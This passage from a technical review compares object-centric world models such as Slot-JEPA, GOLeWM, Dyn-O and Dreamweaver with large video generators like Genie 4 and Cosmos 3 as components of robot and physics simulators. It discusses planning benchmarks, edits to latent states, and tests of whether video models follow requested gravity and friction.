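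DINO-WM has no slots, so slots can't be the main reason for this robustness. Both DINO-WM and the slot model use a frozen encoder pretrained on a large and varied collection of images. The slot model's small lead is also hard to attribute to slots, because it used features from DINOv3, while DINO-WM used the older DINOv2.

Every model failed on PushT when tested on objects with new shapes. An L-shaped block turns differently from a T when pushed, and the training data contained only the T. Separating the block from the background does not provide the missing information about how other shapes move.

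Failure on new shapes may be avoidable, however. In *Slot-JEPA*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) also tested planning with unfamiliar block shapes. Their model succeeded in 58% of cases, compared with 28% for DINO-WM and 30% for LeWM. Slot-JEPA can use transitions it observed earlier in the same environment, which might help it adjust to how a new block moves. The two studies used different test procedures, so their scores are not directly comparable.

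### A cost that measures distance

Slot-JEPA computes a set of slots from reference frames, keeps them fixed and predicts only the masks that show where each slot's content appears. This makes it possible to measure how far an object still has to move.

Comparing predicted and goal masks patch by patch doesn't measure how far an object is from its goal. Suppose a ball covers one patch in a row of 16 and the goal is to have it in patch 14. A plan that leaves it in patch 2 and a better one that brings it to patch 12 get the same score, because each predicted mask differs from the goal mask in two patches. Wen and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which penalizes moving the mask's contents across the image in proportion to the squared distance. With the row's width as the unit of distance, the penalty is 0.56 for the first plan and 0.016 for the second. They also let content appear or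 vanish with a penalty, since a mask shrinks when something covers the object.

On 108 simulated robot-arm cases, Slot-JEPA's cost function correlated much more strongly with the arm's real distance to the goal than a patch-by-patch cost function did. Across three cameras, the rank correlations were 0.79 to 0.89 for Slot-JEPA and 0.35 to 0.53 for patches.

### Slots learned from prediction alone

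Slot-JEPA and C-JEPA use features from large pretrained networks. *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) instead trains its slots from scratch, without pretrained features or reconstruction. To keep the slots from collapsing to near-constant values, it adds a second branch that combines them into one vector for the scene and predicts how that vector changes. A regulariser called SIGReg pushes the distribution of these vectors towards a standard Gaussian. Without SIGReg, success on PushT fell from 98% to 1%.

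Donninelli and Panizon also built a version that learns by drawing frames instead of using the second branch. The table compares success rates on PushT, the cube task, Two-Room (an agent passes through a doorway) and Reacher (an arm must match a pose). The scores for LeWM and DINO-WM come from earlier publications with matching test settings.

| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | PushT | Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
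| LeWM | 84.3% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 67.3% | 79.8% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Slots trained by drawing frames | 99.8% | 84.7% | 81.0% | 63.9% | 82.3% |
| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 99.8% | 83.6% | 96.1% | 92.0% | 92.9% |

Learning to draw frames didn't improve planning in these simple scenes. The version that draws frames matched GOLeWM on the first two tasks but fell 15 points behind on PushT and 28 on the cube. One possible reason is that a small cube contributes little to the pixel error, so a model can draw good frames while encoding the cube's position poorly. Training was unstable when the dynamics loss also updated this version's encoder, so the researchers prevented those updates. The same change barely affected GOLeWM on PushT (97.7% against 98.3%), so it probably doesn't explain the gap there.

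### What a person can no longer check

A decoder lets people watch a rollout. Mosbach and colleagues saw a block dissolve in mid-air and concluded that their encoder needed more training. In C-JEPA, which has no decoder, the same fault would show up only as a bad plan. Slot-JEPA is easier to inspect than C-JEPA because it predicts masks, which show where each slot's content should go, though not what it will look like.

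GOLeWM can show masks for real frames but not for predicted slots. Donninelli and Panizon checked its slots on real frames by training linear readouts of the physical state. For PushT, these recovered the positions of the pusher and the block with correlations of 0.999, and the block's angle with a correlation of 0.94. Such readouts need labelled states, which are easy to get from a simulator but hard to collect in a real setting such as a kitchen, and each readout covers only a quantity chosen in advance.

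A decoder trained afterwards could not reliably recover any colour that the latents had lost, so its video might show the robot lifting the wrong cup with no sign of uncertainty.

Inspecting a model's predicted video can fail to reveal its faults. In Spieler and colleagues' tests, DINO-WM's predicted frames looked plausible, but none of its plans worked. DLPWM's frames had also scored well before Ferraro and colleagues found its fault by plotting its latents. Some failures are easier to diagnose from an explicit position variable than from predicted frames.

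### Objects or pretrained features?

Pretrained features account for most of the robustness to changed colours and backgrounds. The gains in task success are more likely to come from object representations, since several appear in models without pretrained features, as with SOLD's lead on the odd-one-out tasks and Slot-MPC's on Stack and Square. GOLeWM provides a closer comparison because it can plan with either its slots or its single scene vector, both from the same encoder. Using slots raised average success from 83.1% to 92.9%, and success on the cube task by 21 points. Part of this gain could come from extra capacity, as the four slots contain 512 numbers in total and the scene vector 192.

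Slot-JEPA's robot-arm tests compare systems built on the same pretrained features. V-JEPA 2.1, a video network that predicts patch features, succeeded in 35% of cases. Giving it Slot-JEPA's predictor, which retrieves similar past transitions from memory, raised this to 58%. Adding slots and the transport cost raised it to 86%, even though only the two patch-based versions were guided by the target's true position until the arm was within 30 centimetres of it. The predictor therefore accounts for 23 points of the improvement, and slots and the transport cost together account for about 28.

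It is less certain how much of those 28 points comes from the slots themselves. In a two-dimensional task with rearranged rooms, Slot-JEPA's success rate fell from 90% to 78% without the transport cost, slightly below DINO-WM's 82%. For such tasks, Wen and colleagues also built the obstacle layout into the cost, which gave their planner information the others lacked.

Object latents probably add roughly 10 to 40 percentage points when a task involves choosing between objects or moving one with another, and little or nothing otherwise. There are exceptions even among tasks of the first kind. ObjectZero gained nothing from slots in a task with several objects. LeWM scored 84.7% on PushT with neither slots nor pretrained features, the same score that Nazirjonov and colleagues reported for good slots in their own tests.

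It is also unclear how closely a slot has to match an object. GOLeWM has an extra loss that encourages each slot to cover the same content in every frame. Without it, the masks overlapped more and separated objects from the background less well, but success on PushT hardly changed (97.0% against 98.3%, from one training run each). Even in the full model, the slot that covered the pusher also encoded much of the block's position. These results seem to conflict with the close link that Nazirjonov and colleagues found between slot quality and planning. GOLeWM's slots may already have been good enough that improving them further would help planning little. Alternatively, planning may benefit from having several vectors that specialise to some degree, whether or not each one represents a single object.

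## Could object models be components of world simulators?

In 2018, Kosiorek and colleagues suggested using SQAIR as a world model for games such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pacman*, or combining it with Imagination-Augmented Agents, a method in which predicted futures help an agent choose its actions. Researchers have since used object models in much this way, for planning and for training policies. Supplying part of a world simulator is a more ambitious use. The argument for it has three premises:

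1. A simulator has to predict what would happen if someone changed part of the world.
2. A state made up of separate objects allows changes to one object at a time, and new combinations of familiar objects.
3. A model can learn such a state from video.

Therefore, learned object models can supply a simulator's state and dynamics.

This argument relies on the unstated premise that the learned dynamics stay correct after changes that never occurred in the training videos. Suppose that in every training clip the red balls are heavy and the blue ones are light. The dynamics module can then use colour to predict how a ball rebounds. If it does, recolouring a red ball blue changes the predicted rebound, although paint has almost no effect on mass. The prediction is wrong even though the edit affected only one object.

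An object model could play three roles. It could be the whole simulator, which would hold the state, predict how it changes and draw every frame. It could be the core, which would supply the state and dynamics while a separate network drew the frames. Or it could be an agent's internal model, which would only have to predict a few steps ahead well enough for the agent to choose an action, and would correct its errors using the next real frame.

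The evidence is strongest for using object models as internal models. Object latents have helped planners and policies on tasks that involve choosing between objects. *Object-Centric World Model for Language-Guided Manipulation* (Jeong, Chun and colleagues, 2025) predicts future slots from written instructions, and reports better control with less data and computation than models that generate video. But unlike a simulator for testing robots, an internal model can be useful even if it is wrong about most of the scene.

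### Which changes a simulator has to handle

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes a simulator as a system that holds a state, updates it by a rule and renders it into observations. In a conventional simulator, users can read and change the state. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a simulator needs more than realistic motion. A simulator for robotics should predict, for example, how a gripper's friction affects the way it handles objects.

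The first premise is therefore close to a definition, but it covers several kinds of change. An engineer may want to move a cup, add a second cup, make the robot push harder, or find out what would happen on a slippery table. Object latents are well suited to moving or adding a cup, and models such as OP3 and LPWM accept a robot's actions as input. The slippery table is harder because, in most object models, friction and gravity affect predictions only through the weights of the dynamics module, so there is no variable to change. STOVE's unassigned numbers could encode properties such as mass, but someone would first have to work out which number encodes which property.

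### Editing what a model has learned

*Dreamweaver* (Baek, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides each slot further into blocks. Each block takes its value from a learned library of prototypes. One block may encode colour, another shape and another the direction of motion. All objects share the same libraries, so what Dreamweaver learns about "red" from a star can also apply to a square.

Baek and colleagues edited videos by encoding a few opening frames, changing some blocks and letting Dreamweaver continue the video. They swapped the colours or shapes of two objects, changed an object's direction or speed, and gave an object a different "dance", a short pattern of moves. Motion can be edited because Dreamweaver is trained to predict later frames. When they trained it to reconstruct frames instead, its latents contained much less information about motion.

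*Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) edited more complicated scenes from seven games in Procgen, a collection of 2D video games with automatically generated levels. The model encodes a frame into slots and predicts the next slots from the player's actions, using a state-space model for each slot. It also derives two sets of features from every slot. Static features, such as colour, should stay the same over time, while dynamic features, such as position, should change.

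When the researchers swapped the static features of the player's character between two opening states, the 30-step rollouts stayed nearly the same except for the character's colour. Swapping the floor's static features also changed only the floor's colour. The separation between static and dynamic features is imperfect, though. In the game CoinRun, a simple classifier predicted an object's colour values from its dynamic features with 46–48% accuracy, compared with 23–27% from random features.

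Recolouring a character is an easy test because only the character's colours should change in the video that follows. A harder test would put a wall in the character's path, make the same change in the real game and compare the results. Dreamweaver's edits of direction and speed change what happens next, but its objects drift steadily or repeat set patterns. The edits therefore provide little evidence about whether the model still predicts physics, such as the outcome of a collision, correctly after a change.

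### New combinations and more objects

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation that researchers often treat as one. The first is to new combinations of properties in a familiar number of objects, such as a blue cube after training on blue balls and red cubes. The second is to new sets of objects, such as a stack of three blocks after training on stacks of two. The paper notes that researchers have studied the second kind relatively little in object-centric world models.

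There is better evidence for new combinations of properties. Baek and colleagues trained a small network to calculate a value from the most extreme shape, colour and position among the objects in present and future frames. They tested it on objects whose combinations of properties never appeared in training. Accuracy held up well with the latents of Dreamweaver and SysBinder, another model that divides slots into blocks, but fell significantly with those of STEVE and a scene-centric model. STEVE has slots but no blocks, so in this test the model had to separate the properties within each object as well as the objects themselves.

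*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compared encoders more broadly, testing how well they support answering questions about images with unseen combinations of properties. It controlled for the amount and diversity of training data, the size of the representation and the computation available to the network that answers. Object-centric encoders did better on the harder tests and needed fewer images. Ordinary encoders matched or beat them only when the training data was large and varied enough, and usually needed much more computation. The tests used still images, so the results support the premise about new combinations but don't show whether a model can predict what the objects do next.

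Dyn-O tests prediction in new scenes. For each game, the researchers trained on a million transitions from 200 levels, then generated 20-step rollouts across 500 unseen levels. They compared Dyn-O with the scene-centric DreamerV3 and with a version of Dyn-O that treats each image patch as a slot. All three used the same pretrained image encoder. The scores are averages over the games at the final rollout step.

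| Model | Vectors per frame | LPIPS (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | n/a | 0.42 | 692.5 | 15.70 |
| Dyn-O with patches | 196 | 0.41 | 538.4 | 16.10 |
| Dyn-O with objects | 31 or 47 | 0.33 | 361.3 | 16.34 |

Using objects instead of patches lowered FVD by a third, although the object model had at most a quarter as many vectors. The PSNR difference was small, equivalent to about 5% less squared error. In example clips from a game about fish, Dyn-O's predictions for each fish stayed consistent until the 15th step, while the other models lost several small fish before the 10th. The unseen levels have new layouts but the same rules, so the results are evidence of generalisation to new scenes rather than to new physics.

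Some earlier tests used more objects than in training, such as extra balls for R-NEM and R-SQAIR and extra blocks for OP3. The results are encouraging, but the objects were simple and their number at most doubled, whereas a user of a warehouse simulator might want to add fifty boxes.

### Where the objects come from

Dyn-O is weaker evidence that a model can learn objects from video alone. During training, the researchers used masks from SAM2, a pretrained segmentation model, to restrict each slot to one object. They gradually removed this help. The probability of leaving out the masks after a given number of updates was

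log(1 + updates so far) / log(1 + total updates)

If training takes 100,000 updates, this probability reaches 60% after the first 1,000. By the end, the encoder no longer needs SAM2.

On the fish game, Dyn-O's masks had an FG-ARI of 0.80, compared with 0.54 without SAM2, when it often split one fish into several slots. Using SAM2 all the time raised the score to 0.96. The reported rollouts do not include a version that learned its slots without SAM2, so it is unclear whether such slots would still have beaten patches.

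A practical objection is that if a segmenter can supply good masks, there may be little reason to discover objects without labels. For a simulator, this is mostly right, because users care whether the state contains a cup and care little how the model learned to find it. Dropping the requirement to learn from unlabelled video would weaken the third premise but leave the rest of the argument intact.

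An object model needs more than a segmenter, though. A mask shows where a cup is, but the model also needs variables for the cup's appearance and motion, and a way to predict what happens when something hits it. Wang and colleagues also consider SAM2 too slow to run at every step while an agent is playing, so they trained Dyn-O to work without it. Unsupervised discovery remains useful where a segmenter performs poorly or divides the scene differently from what the task requires.

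### Large video models as simulators

Many companies are instead training very large models to generate video and letting users control the result. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) credits OpenAI's Sora with popularising the idea that video generators are world simulators, and notes that later commercial systems have made that idea more convincing. Unlike Sora, newer systems respond to users while the video is running.

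Google DeepMind's Genie 4 is one of the newest world simulators. It was announced in October 2026 as a real-time interactive world simulation with sound (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026) and opened to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan in November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Sessions last about two minutes, twice as long as before, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). Users can also change a world while it is running by describing what they want. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a researcher explains that Genie simulates effects such as rain and spilled water without a game engine, and a user who bumps into a ball can expect it to roll.

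Other systems are intended for robotics. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced a set of models in November 2026. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes one of them, Sim-Bimanual, which predicts camera frames directly from 59 robot joint values. It has 16 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as LPWM. NVIDIA trains the model on its own generated history, as SlotFormer was trained on its own generated slots, to keep small errors from building up until an intended grip dissolves into noise.

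As whole simulators, these systems can generate a far wider variety of scenes than object-centric models can. They also weaken the case for the second premise, because a user can change one object by typing "make the ball red", without a separate latent for the ball. But a change in the picture is useful for simulation only if its consequences are right. A program that tests robots also has to find out whether a cup fell over. It can read this directly from an explicit state, but if it has only video, it needs another model to interpret the pixels.

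### What happens when gravity changes

Li and colleagues tested whether ten video models respond to changes in physical conditions. Each model received an opening image and a written prompt that included values for gravity, friction and initial speed. The 100 cases covered 20 kinds of everyday interaction, such as sliding, collisions and chains of falling dominoes. With four styles of prompt, the models produced 4,000 videos in total.

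To measure gravity in a generated video, the researchers replayed the same scene in a physics simulator with many different values and chose the one whose motion matched best. They estimated friction and speed the same way. Each estimate requires holding the other conditions fixed, because different combinations of values can produce the same motion. For example, a book sliding on a level table slows at a rate of μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravity. If it slows by 2 metres per second squared, friction could be 0.2 with gravity at 10, or 0.4 with gravity at 5.

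Another test used pairs of settings that lead to opposite outcomes. For example, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf, while a slower one leaves the can on the table. A model succeeds on a pair only if both videos show the correct outcome. The table includes four of the ten models, along with simulated videos with correct physics. The pair scores come from the most detailed prompts.

| Videos from | Gravity error | Friction error | Speed error | Objects move in the right order | Both outcomes right |
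|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 73.5% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 54% | 18.7% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 81.8% | 77.0% | 53.5% | 23% | 14.8% |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 28% | 42.1% |
| PhysRVG | 140.3% | 77.7% | 93.4% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Physics simulator | 3.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 99% | n/a |

MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error of the ten models. But when the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², the motion in one of its videos matched a gravity of 11.8 m/s², which is closer to Earth's.

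Some of the large errors occurred because the researchers counted an error of 100% when a selected video had too little motion to measure. But the models also failed to follow changes in the requested gravity. The rank correlation between requested and measured gravity ranged from −0.13 to 0.16 for the models, compared with 0.77 for the simulated videos.

On the pair scores, a model that ignored the changed setting and produced the same outcome twice would get 0%, and one that chose each outcome by coin flip would get about 25%. Nine of the ten models scored below 25% with both prompt styles in the main comparison, even though those prompts described the expected outcomes. When the prompts left out those outcomes, the best model scored 12%. An automatic system judged the outcomes and agreed with people on 79% of events, so small differences between models mean little.

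These tests don't fully separate poor physics from poor use of the prompt. A model might predict how a can falls on the Moon but fail to connect "1.62" with that motion. Fine-tuning one model on simulated videos lowered its gravity error from 94.9% to 69.1%. On four kinds of interaction it had not trained on, its speed error fell from 93.1% to 13.0% in one version and 16.4% in another. Better training data can therefore correct some of the problem. However, one version's pair score with detailed prompts fell from 8.3% to 4.8%, so more accurate motion did not always produce the right outcomes.

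These failures would not have shown up in conventional image scores. Repeating the opening frame throughout the clip gave a higher PSNR than any of the ten models did. PhysRVG had the highest PSNR among the models, but its objects moved only about 1% as far as they should have.

The failures seriously weaken any claim that current video generators are ready to replace physics simulators. They do not show that object models would do better, because the test included none. Rollouts from STOVE, an object model, drifted back to the energy of its training videos, much as MiniMax-H3 produced nearly Earth-like gravity when asked for the Moon's. Separating a scene into objects does not by itself prevent a model from reverting to the conditions most common in its training data.

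According to *WorldReasonBench*, studies of physical laws have also found that strong video models fail on object permanence and causal consistency. Slot models have difficulty preserving an object's identity through occlusion too, so neither approach has a clear advantage on object permanence.

### Can object structure emerge without being built in?

A scene-centric model may learn to represent objects because doing so helps it predict video. Brodjian and colleagues tested this idea in a small artificial world where they could check every answer. Two discs move at constant velocity on a plane, and each frame records what an observer detects along 128 rays. The researchers trained an ordinary transformer with 25 million parameters and no separate latents for the discs to predict the next frame.

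A linear readout recovered the discs' positions and velocities from the transformer's latents with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.31 from the raw frames. This is weak evidence that the model had learned about objects, because a nonlinear readout worked almost as well on a transformer with random weights. But in a version where discs vanished for up to 12 frames, training made a clear difference, so the transformer had learned to keep track of a hidden disc without a latent reserved for it.

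The researchers then tried to move one disc by changing the latents. They scored each edit on a scale from −1 (the next frame matched the original world) to 1 (it matched the edited world). Two methods of changing the latents along the directions that the readouts used scored only −0.10 and −0.16. The disc's position could be read from the latents, but changing them along those directions did not reliably move the disc in the next frame.

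Another method worked better, scoring 0.59. Brodjian and colleagues trained a network to convert a simulator state into latents, then overwrote the transformer's latents at one layer with the network's output. They found that this worked by writing a rough version of the next frame rather than by changing an internal record of where the discs were.

The result shows that edits can be made without separate object latents. But the conversion network needed paired examples of latents and true states, which are easy to get from a simulator but very hard to get for ordinary video. A particle model has a position variable from the start, but slots don't, so slots have less of an advantage.

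Brodjian and colleagues use the idea of a causal state to explain the difficulty. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions for every possible future input, such as a camera movement. Suppose a cup is behind a box in one history but not in the other. If neither the box nor the camera will ever move, both histories lead to the same video, so a predictor doesn't need to distinguish them. It does if the camera can move around the box, because the video could then show whether the cup is there.

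They tested this by changing the viewpoint at each step, so that the latents had to support predictions from any direction. With eight rays, the scores for edits based on readouts rose from 0.21 to 0.55 and from −0.07 to 0.42. The improvement was smaller with 128 rays. It disappeared when the network that drew the next frame could also use the whole history, because the latest latents no longer had to hold all the information.

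This is good evidence that the training task affects whether a model develops an editable state. Training interactive systems might also encourage such a state, since users can look and move in many directions. However, large generators often draw on earlier frames, which may make such a state unnecessary. The experiment used a very simple world and measured the effects of edits only one step ahead, so it can't show what happens in a model like Genie 4.

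### Does scale make built-in objects unnecessary?

Supporters of large video models can argue that a general model with enough data will learn whatever structure it needs, and that building in objects would restrict it. The question-answering study gives this view some support, because ordinary encoders caught up once the data was large and varied enough. Genie 4's range of worlds also supports it somewhat, especially since LPWM needs separate training for each type of scene.

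Scale helps less if ordinary prediction does not require the missing information. In the world of moving discs, the transformer already predicted the next frame nearly as well as possible, so training a larger model to reduce prediction error would have done little to change how it represented the discs. Video of the real world is much harder to predict, and larger models may still gain a great deal from it. But most recordings show only one outcome of each situation, and they rarely include, for example, the same can on the same table with half the friction.

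Such examples can come from simulators, robots or interactive games, and would help both approaches. Building in object latents is most likely to be worthwhile when data and computation are limited, or when a program has to read and change the state. Otherwise, a large scene-centric model is more promising as the whole simulator.

### Water, cloth and crowds

The survey *World Models* points out that object-centric models assume a scene can be cleanly divided into separate objects. Spilled water has no fixed number of parts, and a folded cloth can touch itself in many places. People in a dense crowd are separate objects, but a model may not be able to detect the boundaries between them.

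Slots and particles can still render these scenes. A slot could represent a whole puddle, or several particles could each cover part of it. But the latents might then no longer match anything a user wants to change, and the dynamics module would have to learn how the parts hold together. Dividing a material into parts is a sound idea, since conventional simulators often divide water or cloth into many small elements, but they have explicit rules for how neighbouring elements affect one another.

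Scenes with many elements are also a problem. If every object can influence every other, ten objects have 90 directed pairs and a thousand have 999,000. A model can reduce the number of pairs by considering mainly neighbours, as SILOT does, or ignore interactions, as SCALOR does. Object latents therefore seem better suited to modelling a robot moving cups than a flood, and a simulator could use different representations for different parts of a scene.

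### Joining an object state to a neural renderer

A hybrid simulator can keep an explicit state for whatever must be correct and let a neural network generate the visual details. Brodjian and colleagues note that conventional simulators can express only what someone has specified, while generative models can fill in plausible details. For example, if a user turns around in a half-specified room, a generative model can draw the parts no one specified.

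With NVIDIA's Sim-Transfer model, according to O'Shei, a conventional physics simulator calculates contacts, depth and object outlines, and a neural network turns them into realistic camera images. O'Shei considers this far more reliable for checking robot policies than predicting frames directly from a robot's movements. That is reasonable, since video models respond poorly to changed physics, but O'Shei's post includes no measurements comparing the two approaches.

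Other hybrids build the explicit state from real scenes. *World Models* describes DreMa, which lets users manipulate individual objects by combining a physics simulator with Gaussian splatting, a way of representing a 3D scene as many small coloured blobs. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system from SceniX, which World Labs acquired in July. The system turns a real robot task into many controllable simulations for training and testing policies.

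A learned object model could replace the physics simulator in such a system. It would predict the next state, and the renderer would compensate for the object model's weak decoder. Current object models do not provide everything a renderer like Sim-Transfer's needs. They can output masks, but LPWM uses depth only to determine which particle is in front, and none of the models outputs contacts. Training on measured depth, as in SAVi++, might provide some of the missing geometry.

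The renderer would also need checking, because it could draw an upright cup from a state in which the cup has fallen. Li and colleagues used a segmentation model to track objects in generated videos, and a hybrid could use the same method to compare each frame with the state it was rendered from.

The main alternative to a learned object model is a physics simulator, whose equations stay the same when someone changes gravity or adds another box. However, a physics simulator needs the shape, mass and friction of every object, which can be hard to measure. A learned object model would be most useful where those values are unknown but plenty of video is available. The fairest test would be to use the same recordings of a robot at work to train the object model and to estimate the simulator's physical parameters, then compare how well each predicts the performance of new policies on the real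 robot.
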